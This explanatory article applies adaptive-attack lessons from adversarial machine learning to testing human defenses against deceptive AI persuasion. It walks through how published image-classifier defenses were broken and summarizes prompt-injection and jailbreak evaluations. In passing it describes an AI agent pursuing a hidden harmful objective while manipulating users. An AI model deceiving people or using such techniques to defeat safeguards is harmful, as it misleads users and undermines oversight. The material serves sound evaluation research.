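# Testing human defenses against deceptive AI arguments: lessons from adaptive attacks in machine learning

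## What is the difference between a fixed and an adaptive test of a defense?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make a trained model fail and how its builders can prevent that. Much of the field concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that others soon showed most of them to be wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even the simplest version of the problem, in which the attacker may make only tiny changes to an image, remains "largely unsolved".

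Psychologists work on human defenses. A human defense is any training, prompt, warning or format meant to help people resist deception, and some researchers now test these defenses against deceptive AI systems. Anyone testing a defense, whether for a model or a person, has to decide where the attacks come from. In a fixed test, the tester collects the attacks first and counts how many get past the defense. In an adaptive test, the tester gives the defense to an attacker, who then devises attacks against it. The same defense can do well on a fixed test and very badly on an adaptive one.

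### Adversarial examples and threat models

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. An image classifier (a program that assigns a label to a picture) correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

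They attribute the effect to addition. Take a simple model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker changes every value by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size $m$, the total changes by $\epsilon m n$. A photograph has so many values that the total can change a lot even though each individual change is tiny. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so a classifier can handle noise well and still fail on a change an attacker has chosen.

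A defense is any change to a model's design, training or inputs that is meant to keep its answers correct under attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested adversarial training, a defense still in use, in which the model learns from adversarial examples along with ordinary ones. On images of handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But both figures are for a single attack method, the same one used to generate the training examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that training and testing with the same attack is likely to overstate how robust a model is.

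A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it may change and what resources it has. For an image classifier, the threat model might be that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the classifier, and may change each pixel's value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

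The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's scores for every possible answer and those who see only the final answer, and therefore learn much less from each try.

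Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how the defense works. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this assumption to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Under the second rule, a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals the system, so only the key has to be secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

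The principle does allow some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A password can meet both conditions, but a public course on spotting manipulation meets neither, since anyone can enrol and its teachers cannot replace what thousands of graduates have already learned.

### The average and the maximum

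The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong answer, belief or action. Write $s(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against targets that have the defense. A static test, also called a fixed test, uses $n$ attacks that someone chose without regard to the defense, and reports their average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i)$$

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or tunes with the particular defense in mind. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add a condition about timing: the attacker starts after the defender has specified the defense completely. If the defender then patches the defense, the attacker gets another turn. Borrowing an attack that broke some earlier defense does not meet the standard either, a shortcut that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive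 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found to be common. An adaptive test reports the best that such an attacker can do:

$$\max_{a \in A_B} s(a)$$

Here $B$ is the attack budget (how many tries, how much computing or how many people the attacker may use), and $A_B$ is the set of attacks that a search of that size could find. The tester has to measure $s$ on defended targets that played no part in the search, because otherwise luck inflates the result. Suppose an attacker tries 200 messages on 20 people each, and every message has a true success rate of 60%. The luckiest message will most likely score 85% or 90%, then drop back to about 60% when the attacker tries it on new people.

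The formula usual in image research is slightly different. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $x'$ an altered copy within distance $\epsilon$, and $L$ a measure of how wrong the classifier $f$ is. The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker may search afresh for the worst change to each separate image. That works because a classifier is the same after a thousand failed attempts as it was before. A person who has just seen through ten bad arguments is no longer the same target, and so for people it makes more sense to search for an attack on one group and measure it on another.

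A few hundred random draws are often enough to estimate the average, but they can miss the rare failures that an attacker searches for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

A good static result supports a claim about the $n$ attacks in the test. If those attacks are a fair sample of what people meet in some setting, it also supports a claim about that setting for as long as nobody there reacts to the defense. Carlini and colleagues consider such evidence "necessary but not sufficient" and of very limited use. That seems right when an adversary will respond to the defense, but too harsh otherwise. For example, a school that wants to protect its pupils from hoaxes that have circulated unchanged for years has good reason to measure how well a defense works against them on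 average.

An adaptive test supports a different claim, that an attacker with budget $B$ can succeed at least this often. It cannot rule out a better attack, because the search may have missed it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender must show that there is none. A low success rate is therefore only as convincing as the effort behind the search, and even a failed search can mislead. For example, many attacks on images follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel. Some defenses spoil the gradient but leave the model just as easy to fool by another route. Athalye and colleagues named this property of a defense obfuscated gradients.

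Researchers disagree about how large $B$ should be. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, and they don't count it as working if an attacker can break it with a day of rented hardware. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes whether an attack is possible from whether it is feasible, and compares attacks that use the same amount of resources. The second approach is hard to avoid when testing human defenses, because each try takes up somebody's attention. Most researchers could not run a search that needs 50,000 trained volunteers, though the owner of a popular chatbot perhaps could.

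Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, has measured both quantities on the same defenses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed injection templates with attacks that were revised in response to the defended agent's behavior. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% for the templates and 41.8% for the adaptive attacks. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Cost limited the adaptive attacks to 40 vulnerable cases per model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The static figures also use the best template for each defense. Averaging over the templates, as the static formula does, would have given a lower or equal figure.

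### Defenses for people, and an invented example

Three kinds of human defense matter most here. The oldest is inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened or explained form of a deceptive argument or technique so that they resist it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts that William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, says an inoculation has two parts, a warning that somebody may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. An inoculation may address a single false claim or a technique that recurs across many claims, such as emotional manipulation or faulty logic. The person may read a ready-made refutation or have to produce one.

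A critical-thinking prompt is an instruction or required step that makes a reader examine a claim before accepting it, for instance by writing down what evidence would show it to be false. A questioning format changes the exchange so that the source phrases its claims as questions, or so that the person or an opponent of the source can cross-examine the source.

In this invented example, a course teaches people to recognize a list of persuasion techniques, much like the technique-based inoculation that *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes. The testers collect 100 deceptive texts, of which 90 use techniques on the list and 10 use other techniques. Untrained readers fall for 60% of each kind. Trained readers fall for 10% of the texts that use taught techniques and 60% of the rest.

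| | Untrained readers | Trained readers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 texts with taught techniques | 60% | 10% |
| 10 texts with untaught techniques | 60% | 60% |
| Average over all 100 (static test) | 60% | 15% |
| A persuader who uses only untaught techniques | 60% | 60% |

In the static test, the rate at which readers are fooled falls from 60% to 15%, since $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 60 = 15$. But a persuader who uses only untaught techniques still fools 60% of the trained readers, the same as without the course. The 15% depends on the mix of texts as much as on the course. It would be 35% if fifty of the hundred texts used untaught techniques, and 10% if none did.

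Knowledge and budget can substitute for each other in this example. A persuader who has read the syllabus doesn't need to search for an untaught technique. One who knows nothing about the course and draws texts at random from the same pool has a 90% chance of finding one within 22 draws. Ten trained readers per text would usually be enough to tell a 60% text from a 10% one, so the search would take about 220 readers.

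The example makes two assumptions that are unfavorable to the course. First, it assumes that training does nothing against untaught techniques, whereas *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found "umbrella protection", or resistance to arguments the treatment never mentioned. If training cut the success rate of untaught techniques from 60% to 40%, the static test result would barely change (13%), and a persuader who avoided the syllabus would succeed 40% of the time. The course would then lower that persuader's success rate by 20 points, well short of the 47 that the static test suggests. Second, the example assumes that untaught techniques work as well on untrained readers as taught ones do. A good course might cover the most effective techniques and leave persuaders with only weak ones, which would help even if they knew the whole syllabus.

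A defense can also do well on either test simply by teaching people to believe nothing. An experiment therefore needs a benign condition, in which people receive honest messages, to show whether the defense also makes them reject good advice. The equivalent for a classifier is its accuracy on unaltered images, which Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to report.

### Five kinds of attack on a person

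Attacks on a human defense differ in what information the persuader can use. The simplest is a fixed message, which is the same for everyone and chosen without regard to the defense. Such a message can be long. *Assessing inoculation’s effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda* mentions inoculation studies that used a 40-minute clip from a conspiracy-theory film as the attack.

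A conversational persuader responds to the person but has not been told about the defense. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 participants sought advice from an AI agent that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective, and some of them saw disclosures of its manipulative tactics as they talked. Whether an agent like this counts as conversational in this narrow sense depends on what its designers told it about the defense and whether they tuned it on people who had the defense.

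A generally optimized persuader has been tuned to succeed on people or models that lack the defense. It may be much more persuasive than an ordinary writer, but in the invented example its tuning doesn't favor untaught techniques, because untrained readers fall for taught and untaught techniques equally often. Nasr and colleagues make the same criticism of language model tests, in which researchers often run a generic search algorithm without adapting it to the defense.

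A defense-informed persuader has a description of the defense. Given the syllabus, it can avoid every listed technique on the first attempt, but it still has to guess which of the remaining techniques will work on graduates. Designers revise a defense-optimized persuader through repeated trials against people who have the defense, or stand-ins such as AI models that play trained readers, and keep what works. This persuader may never have had access to the syllabus. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds "adaptive". NIST ties the term to knowledge of the defense, while the adaptive attackers in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* had only black-box access and learned from outcomes. The distinction is useful in tests with people because tuning a persuader requires hundreds of graduates, while informing it about the course requires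 only a paragraph of text.

Choosing attacks with the defense in mind can make them much more effective, but it doesn't always help. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of choosing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. One way ignored the defense and the other took it into account. It scored both on held-out trials with the defense in place. On the model Gemma 3, attacks chosen without regard to the defense reached a risk of 0.57, and attacks chosen with it in mind reached 0.87. Raising the number of test queries behind each choice from 4 to 16 added only 0.02 to the higher figure. On another model, Qwen 3.8, every figure stayed below 0.05, and taking the defense into account helped only with the largest number of queries.

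A persuader can reply to a person without adapting to the defense that person was taught. A good conversationalist picks up on the person's doubts, answers them and changes its approach when an argument fails, all of which relies on information about the person. Some of that may also be indirect information about the course, as when a graduate says "that's just fear-mongering" and the persuader tries something else. In the invented example, a persuader that draws five techniques at random in one conversation has a 41% chance of hitting at least one that the course left out. But it may not identify why that technique worked, and unless somebody carries the discovery over to the next conversation, it starts from scratch with the next graduate. A printed leaflet can't reply to anyone, but it is an adaptive attack if its writer has read the syllabus and used only techniques that the course leaves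 out.

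## How did published image-classifier defenses fail when attackers adapted?

### Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2016

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a defense that changes how a classifier learns. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each possible label, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

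$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and uses the second network at temperature 1.

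The defense appeared to work well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The gradients that the attack followed shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that small changes to an image now had little effect on the network.

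Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) traced the defense's apparent success to rounding. A network trained at temperature 100 produces scores about 100 times larger than usual. At temperature 1, scores of that size give one label a probability of almost exactly 1, and the computer rounds the other probabilities and the gradient to zero. Adversarial examples still existed, but the attack needed the gradient to find them. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature before the softmax and made two other minor changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86%. They note that this comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it shows no sign that distillation gave any protection.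 Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented three new attacks, all of which succeeded every time on distilled networks.

The original evaluation did not test an attacker who knew about the temperature. It found that attack success fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. One would expect this decline even if a higher temperature only did more damage to the gradient, although an apparent dose-response curve is usually good evidence that a treatment works.

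### Ten detectors, 2017

Since it was hard to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has to train a copy and hope that attacks on the copy also work on the original.

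Their attack searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

where the first term measures how far $x'$ is from the original image $x$, and $\ell$ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves towards the label the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. To adapt the attack to a detector, they rewrote the penalty so that it also stayed high for as long as the detector would raise the alarm.

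Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. When the attacker knew, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave only a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

| What the detector relied on | Result in Carlini and Wagner's tests |
|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label | A tailored attack always succeeded, with changes 10% larger on digits |
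| A second network that sorts images into natural and adversarial | A tailored attack always succeeded, with changes about 10% larger on digits |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% of a stronger standard attack, with 28% false alarms; useless against a tailored one |
| Unusual patterns in the image | No difference between natural and adversarial photographs |
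| Discarding all but the main patterns in the image | Less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| Unusual patterns in the inner layers | First stage caught 62% of adversarial digits from a stronger standard attack, with 37% false alarms |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Could not tell 100 adversarial digits from natural ones |
| Unusual activity in the last hidden layer | Useless on photographs; on digits, a tailored attack needed changes that people might begin to notice |
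| Unsteady answers when parts of the network switch off at random | A tailored attack succeeded 98% of the time, with larger changes |
| Blurring the image first | A tailored attack needed no larger changes |

The detector that looked for unusual patterns in the image relied on a real difference that turned out to be useless. Adversarial digits contain more of certain faint patterns than natural digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of an empty frame, so the border pixels of a natural digit are nearly always zero, while the usual attacks left slight marks there. The difference had more to do with MNIST than with adversarial examples. An attacker who knew about the detector could avoid adding those patterns, and the difference did not exist in color photographs, which have no empty frame.

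The detector that switched off parts of the network at random came closest to withstanding attack. It runs the same image through the network about thirty times and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They found that the penalty in their attack varied too much in size for the search to make progress. An attack with a new penalty, which added up the results from several fixed versions of the network, succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust detector and could truthfully have said that they had tried an adaptive attack. They do credit the detector with forcing the attacker to make changes five times larger on photographs, though these were still too small to see.

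Most of the original evaluations used weak attacks, such as the one-step method that produced the panda labelled "gibbon". Many did not test on color photographs or against an attacker trying to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers run both tests, use stronger attacks, publish their code and report how often a detector rejects natural images. They admit this advice may seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

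### Following the gradient

By 2018, researchers were routinely testing defenses with stronger attacks that take many small steps. The standard one is projected gradient descent. Starting from the original image or a random point near it, the attacker repeatedly computes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

As before, $L$ is the classifier's error on an image with true label $y$, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error. The projection, $\mathrm{Proj}$, then pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the threat model allows. An attack may take a thousand of these steps. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple programs of this kind broke image defenses far more reliably than any person could, but that the same has not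 been true of defenses for language models.

The attack method needs a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways a defense can spoil the gradient and proposed a way for attackers to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step that changes in jumps. Suppose the defender passes every image through a preprocessor $g$ that cleans it up, for example by rounding pixel values, and then hands the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is

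$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f(g(x))$$

where $J_g$ is a table of how much each output pixel of $g$ changes when each input pixel changes. If $g$ rounds, a tiny change to the input usually makes no difference to the output. Every entry in $J_g$ is then zero, and so is the gradient.

But a preprocessor has to leave a picture looking much the same, or the classifier would no longer recognize ordinary images. So $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that $g$ does nothing, which means replacing $J_g$ with the identity matrix:

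$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the image $\hat{x}$ through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to $\hat{x}$.

In a simple example, a preprocessor rounds a pixel's value of 0.62 to the nearest tenth, the error is three times the rounded value, and the attacker may change the pixel by at most 0.031. The true gradient at 0.62 is zero, because 0.62 and 0.63 both round to 0.6, so projected gradient descent would never move the pixel. The approximate gradient is 3, so the attacker increases the pixel's value. Three steps of 0.01 and a fourth that the projection cuts to 0.001 bring it to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7 and raises the error from 1.8 to 2.1.

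Athalye and colleagues call this remedy backward pass differentiable approximation. A gradient calculation has a forward pass, which computes the network's answer, and a backward pass, which works out how each pixel contributed to that answer. The attacker uses the approximation only on the backward pass. When the researchers used it on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times weaker against another. The method works for a troublesome layer anywhere in a network, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves roughly like that layer.

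Stochastic gradients come from defenses that involve chance, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw shows how to fool the network on that draw, and the next draw may need a different change. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_k}(x, y)$$

Here $L_{r_k}$ is the network's error on draw $r_k$. An attacker who follows the average $\bar{g}$ finds a change that works on most draws. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network.

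Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense repeats a calculation many times. Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. Given an image to classify, the defense searches step by step for the $z$ that generates the closest match, then classifies the generated image instead. The gradient through this search multiplies together one factor for each step, and a product of many factors tends to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large.

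The attacker can solve this problem by reparameterization, which means finding a function $h$ whose outputs the defense leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and searching over $z$ instead of over pixels. Since $f(g(h(z)))$ then equals $f(h(z))$, the attacker can skip the long calculation. For Defense-GAN, $h$ can be the generator itself, and some of the digits it could produce were adversarial examples. If Defense-GAN had always found the closest digit, this attack would have succeeded every time. The real defense searches imperfectly and often landed on a different digit, so the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

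### Nine defenses at one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues looked at defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

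| Defense | Gradient problem | Images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations (compression, rebuilding from patches of clean images) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detects images by their distance from their neighbors) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
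| Stochastic activation pruning (randomly switches off parts of the network) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (average) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
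| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

ImageNet is a much harder collection of photographs. Changes are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The designers of thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend also proposed adding adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy without it. The 55% for Defense-GAN overstates the strength of the idea behind it, since the theoretical attack would have left 0% accuracy.

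All nine papers had argued that their defenses would withstand adaptive attackers, and several had tried hard to meet that standard. The random resizing paper tested its defense against an attack that used a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. It dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation needs only a sample of the patterns at each step, and it cut the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and also considered a direct attack on the whole system too difficult. Backward pass differentiable approximation made such an attack possible and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

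The researchers behind the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had argued that it was hard to evade, though they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense. Their own adaptive attack on it never worked, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack's gradient pointed in unhelpful directions. They beat the detector with an attack that ignored it and looked for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. An adaptive attack can do worse than one that ignores the defense if its search method is broken.

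Athalye and colleagues list four signs that a test may be misleading in this way. The first is that an attack with a single step does better than an attack with many. The longer attack can do everything the shorter one can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The second is that attackers with full knowledge do worse than attackers without it, who can't use the gradient. The third is that an attack falls short of 100% success when it may change the image without limit, since it could always replace the whole picture. The fourth is that random guessing, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. A tester can look for these signs without knowing how to break the defense, because each involves comparing an attack with another that should be weaker or with a result that has to be possible. That could make them useful in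 studies with people too.

Some of these signs already appeared in the ICLR papers. With adversarial training added, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against its designers' attack, which used full knowledge of the defense, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. An unlimited attack on Defense-GAN succeeded less than 5% of the time on the strongest model. Athalye and colleagues saw at least one of the four signs in every defense they knew of with this kind of problem, but they don't guarantee that this will always be true.

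### Thirteen more defenses, and a standard attack

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks more often. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no papers proposing a defense did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defenses from three major conferences and got past every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all published defenses. But they made their selection before they knew how the attacks would turn out, and they reported every case.

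No new techniques were necessary this time, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Complicated defenses often depended on one or two components, which attackers could target directly. Some defenders had designed their attack to increase a poor measure of error, so even a perfect search could have ended with an image the classifier still labelled correctly. Attackers often got past detectors by altering an image, say of a cat, until the network's inner layers responded to it as they did to a natural image of something else, such as a dog. Adding adversarial training did not make weak defenses robust, and many combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. This had already happened with thermometer encoding, which kept only 30% accuracy when combined with adversarial training. When the training examples come from a weak attack, the model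 learns to resist only weak attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how much automation could still do. Its program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that will produce an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and uses only the classifier's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. One of the gradient attacks uses a measure of error that stays the same when all the scores grow by a constant factor, which removes the problem that had made defensive distillation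 look strong.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of them. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes the gradient useless by setting all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. Its reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs no gradient and reduced accuracy to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%.

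AutoAttack is between a static test and an adaptive one. It searches for changes that fool the particular model being tested, but it uses the same search method against every defense. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimal test, and a defense from 2024 shows why. The defense combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines label predictions from the network's inner layers. Its inventors had tested it with AutoAttack and also showed that changes aimed at the label "cat" looked somewhat like a cat to a person, as they often do with robust models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defense and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 11% under their own attack.

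The attack improved in stages. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps lowered the defense's accuracy to 54%. The voting rule was interfering with the gradient, so the attackers replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version and tested the resulting images on the real defense. Accuracy fell to 33%. Averaging over the random noise lowered it to 28%, and more steps, more averaging and a different measure of error produced the remaining drop. These figures are slightly imprecise because they come from 100 test images, but the overall drop is far too large to be chance.

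Attackers also make mistakes. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed image changes ten times larger than the threat model permitted, which made the defense look worse than it was. One of the defense's inventors found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that failed under later analysis. It also tested whether AI agents could automate the attackers' work. Given a paper and its code, the best agent succeeded against 21% of defenses as originally published. Another agent succeeded against 75% of simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. Both agents used language models from early 2025 or before. Today's models are far better at programming,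 so these rates are probably well out of date, and a tailored attack may soon take little more effort than running AutoAttack.

### What survived

Zhang and colleagues count three approaches that have held up. Adversarial training is the best known. Its modern form, which Madry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018, chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

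The inner maximum is the worst-case loss over changes $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$. During training, the defender runs projected gradient descent on the current network to find damaging changes, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed images correctly. The attacks change as the network does, so the network trains against an attacker who keeps adapting to it. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove any of Madry and colleagues' claims for this defense. The paper on cascade adversarial training also held up, because its researchers had used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%.

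Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may do poorly against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

The other two approaches offer guarantees. Certification computes a level of accuracy that no attack within the threat model can push the classifier below. On one MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, the certified bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so no such attack could have lowered it by even one more percentage point. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, often around a thousand, and combines the answers, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that models with provable guarantees were still well behind adversarially trained ones on photographs when the attacker could make larger changes.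 A guarantee also covers only its own threat model, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

The best robust accuracy has risen a good deal. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 44.04% against AutoAttack when the attack was released. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, none of them newer than 2024. The best scored 75.28% under the same threat model, a change of at most 8 out of 255 per pixel. It combines a large adversarially trained network with *MeanSparse* (2024), a step applied after training that removes small variations in the network's internal signals. The underlying network appears to be the one from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which scored 73.71% and which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026)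 still ranks first. The extra 1.6 points should be treated with more caution than the rest of the gain, because AutoAttack is not tailored to the added step.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images. The top model labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared under this threat model were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than that undefended model. Papers on robust models seldom mention this gap because they usually report only the defended model's accuracy.

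Perfect robustness may not be possible under this threat model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fitted curves to the results of models of different sizes and found that accuracy would level off below 100% however much computing power went into training. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the paper's best network had got wrong. The permitted changes had altered those images so much that the original label was arguably no longer correct.

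## Did defenses for language models repeat the mistake?

Language models are a closer comparison for people than image classifiers are, because the attacks are ordinary text and some of the best attackers are human. Human attackers can try a message, see what happens and rewrite it, so they don't need a gradient. Researchers have published many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most evaluations of these defenses repeated the mistake, although practice began to improve in 2026.

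### Twelve defenses, 2025

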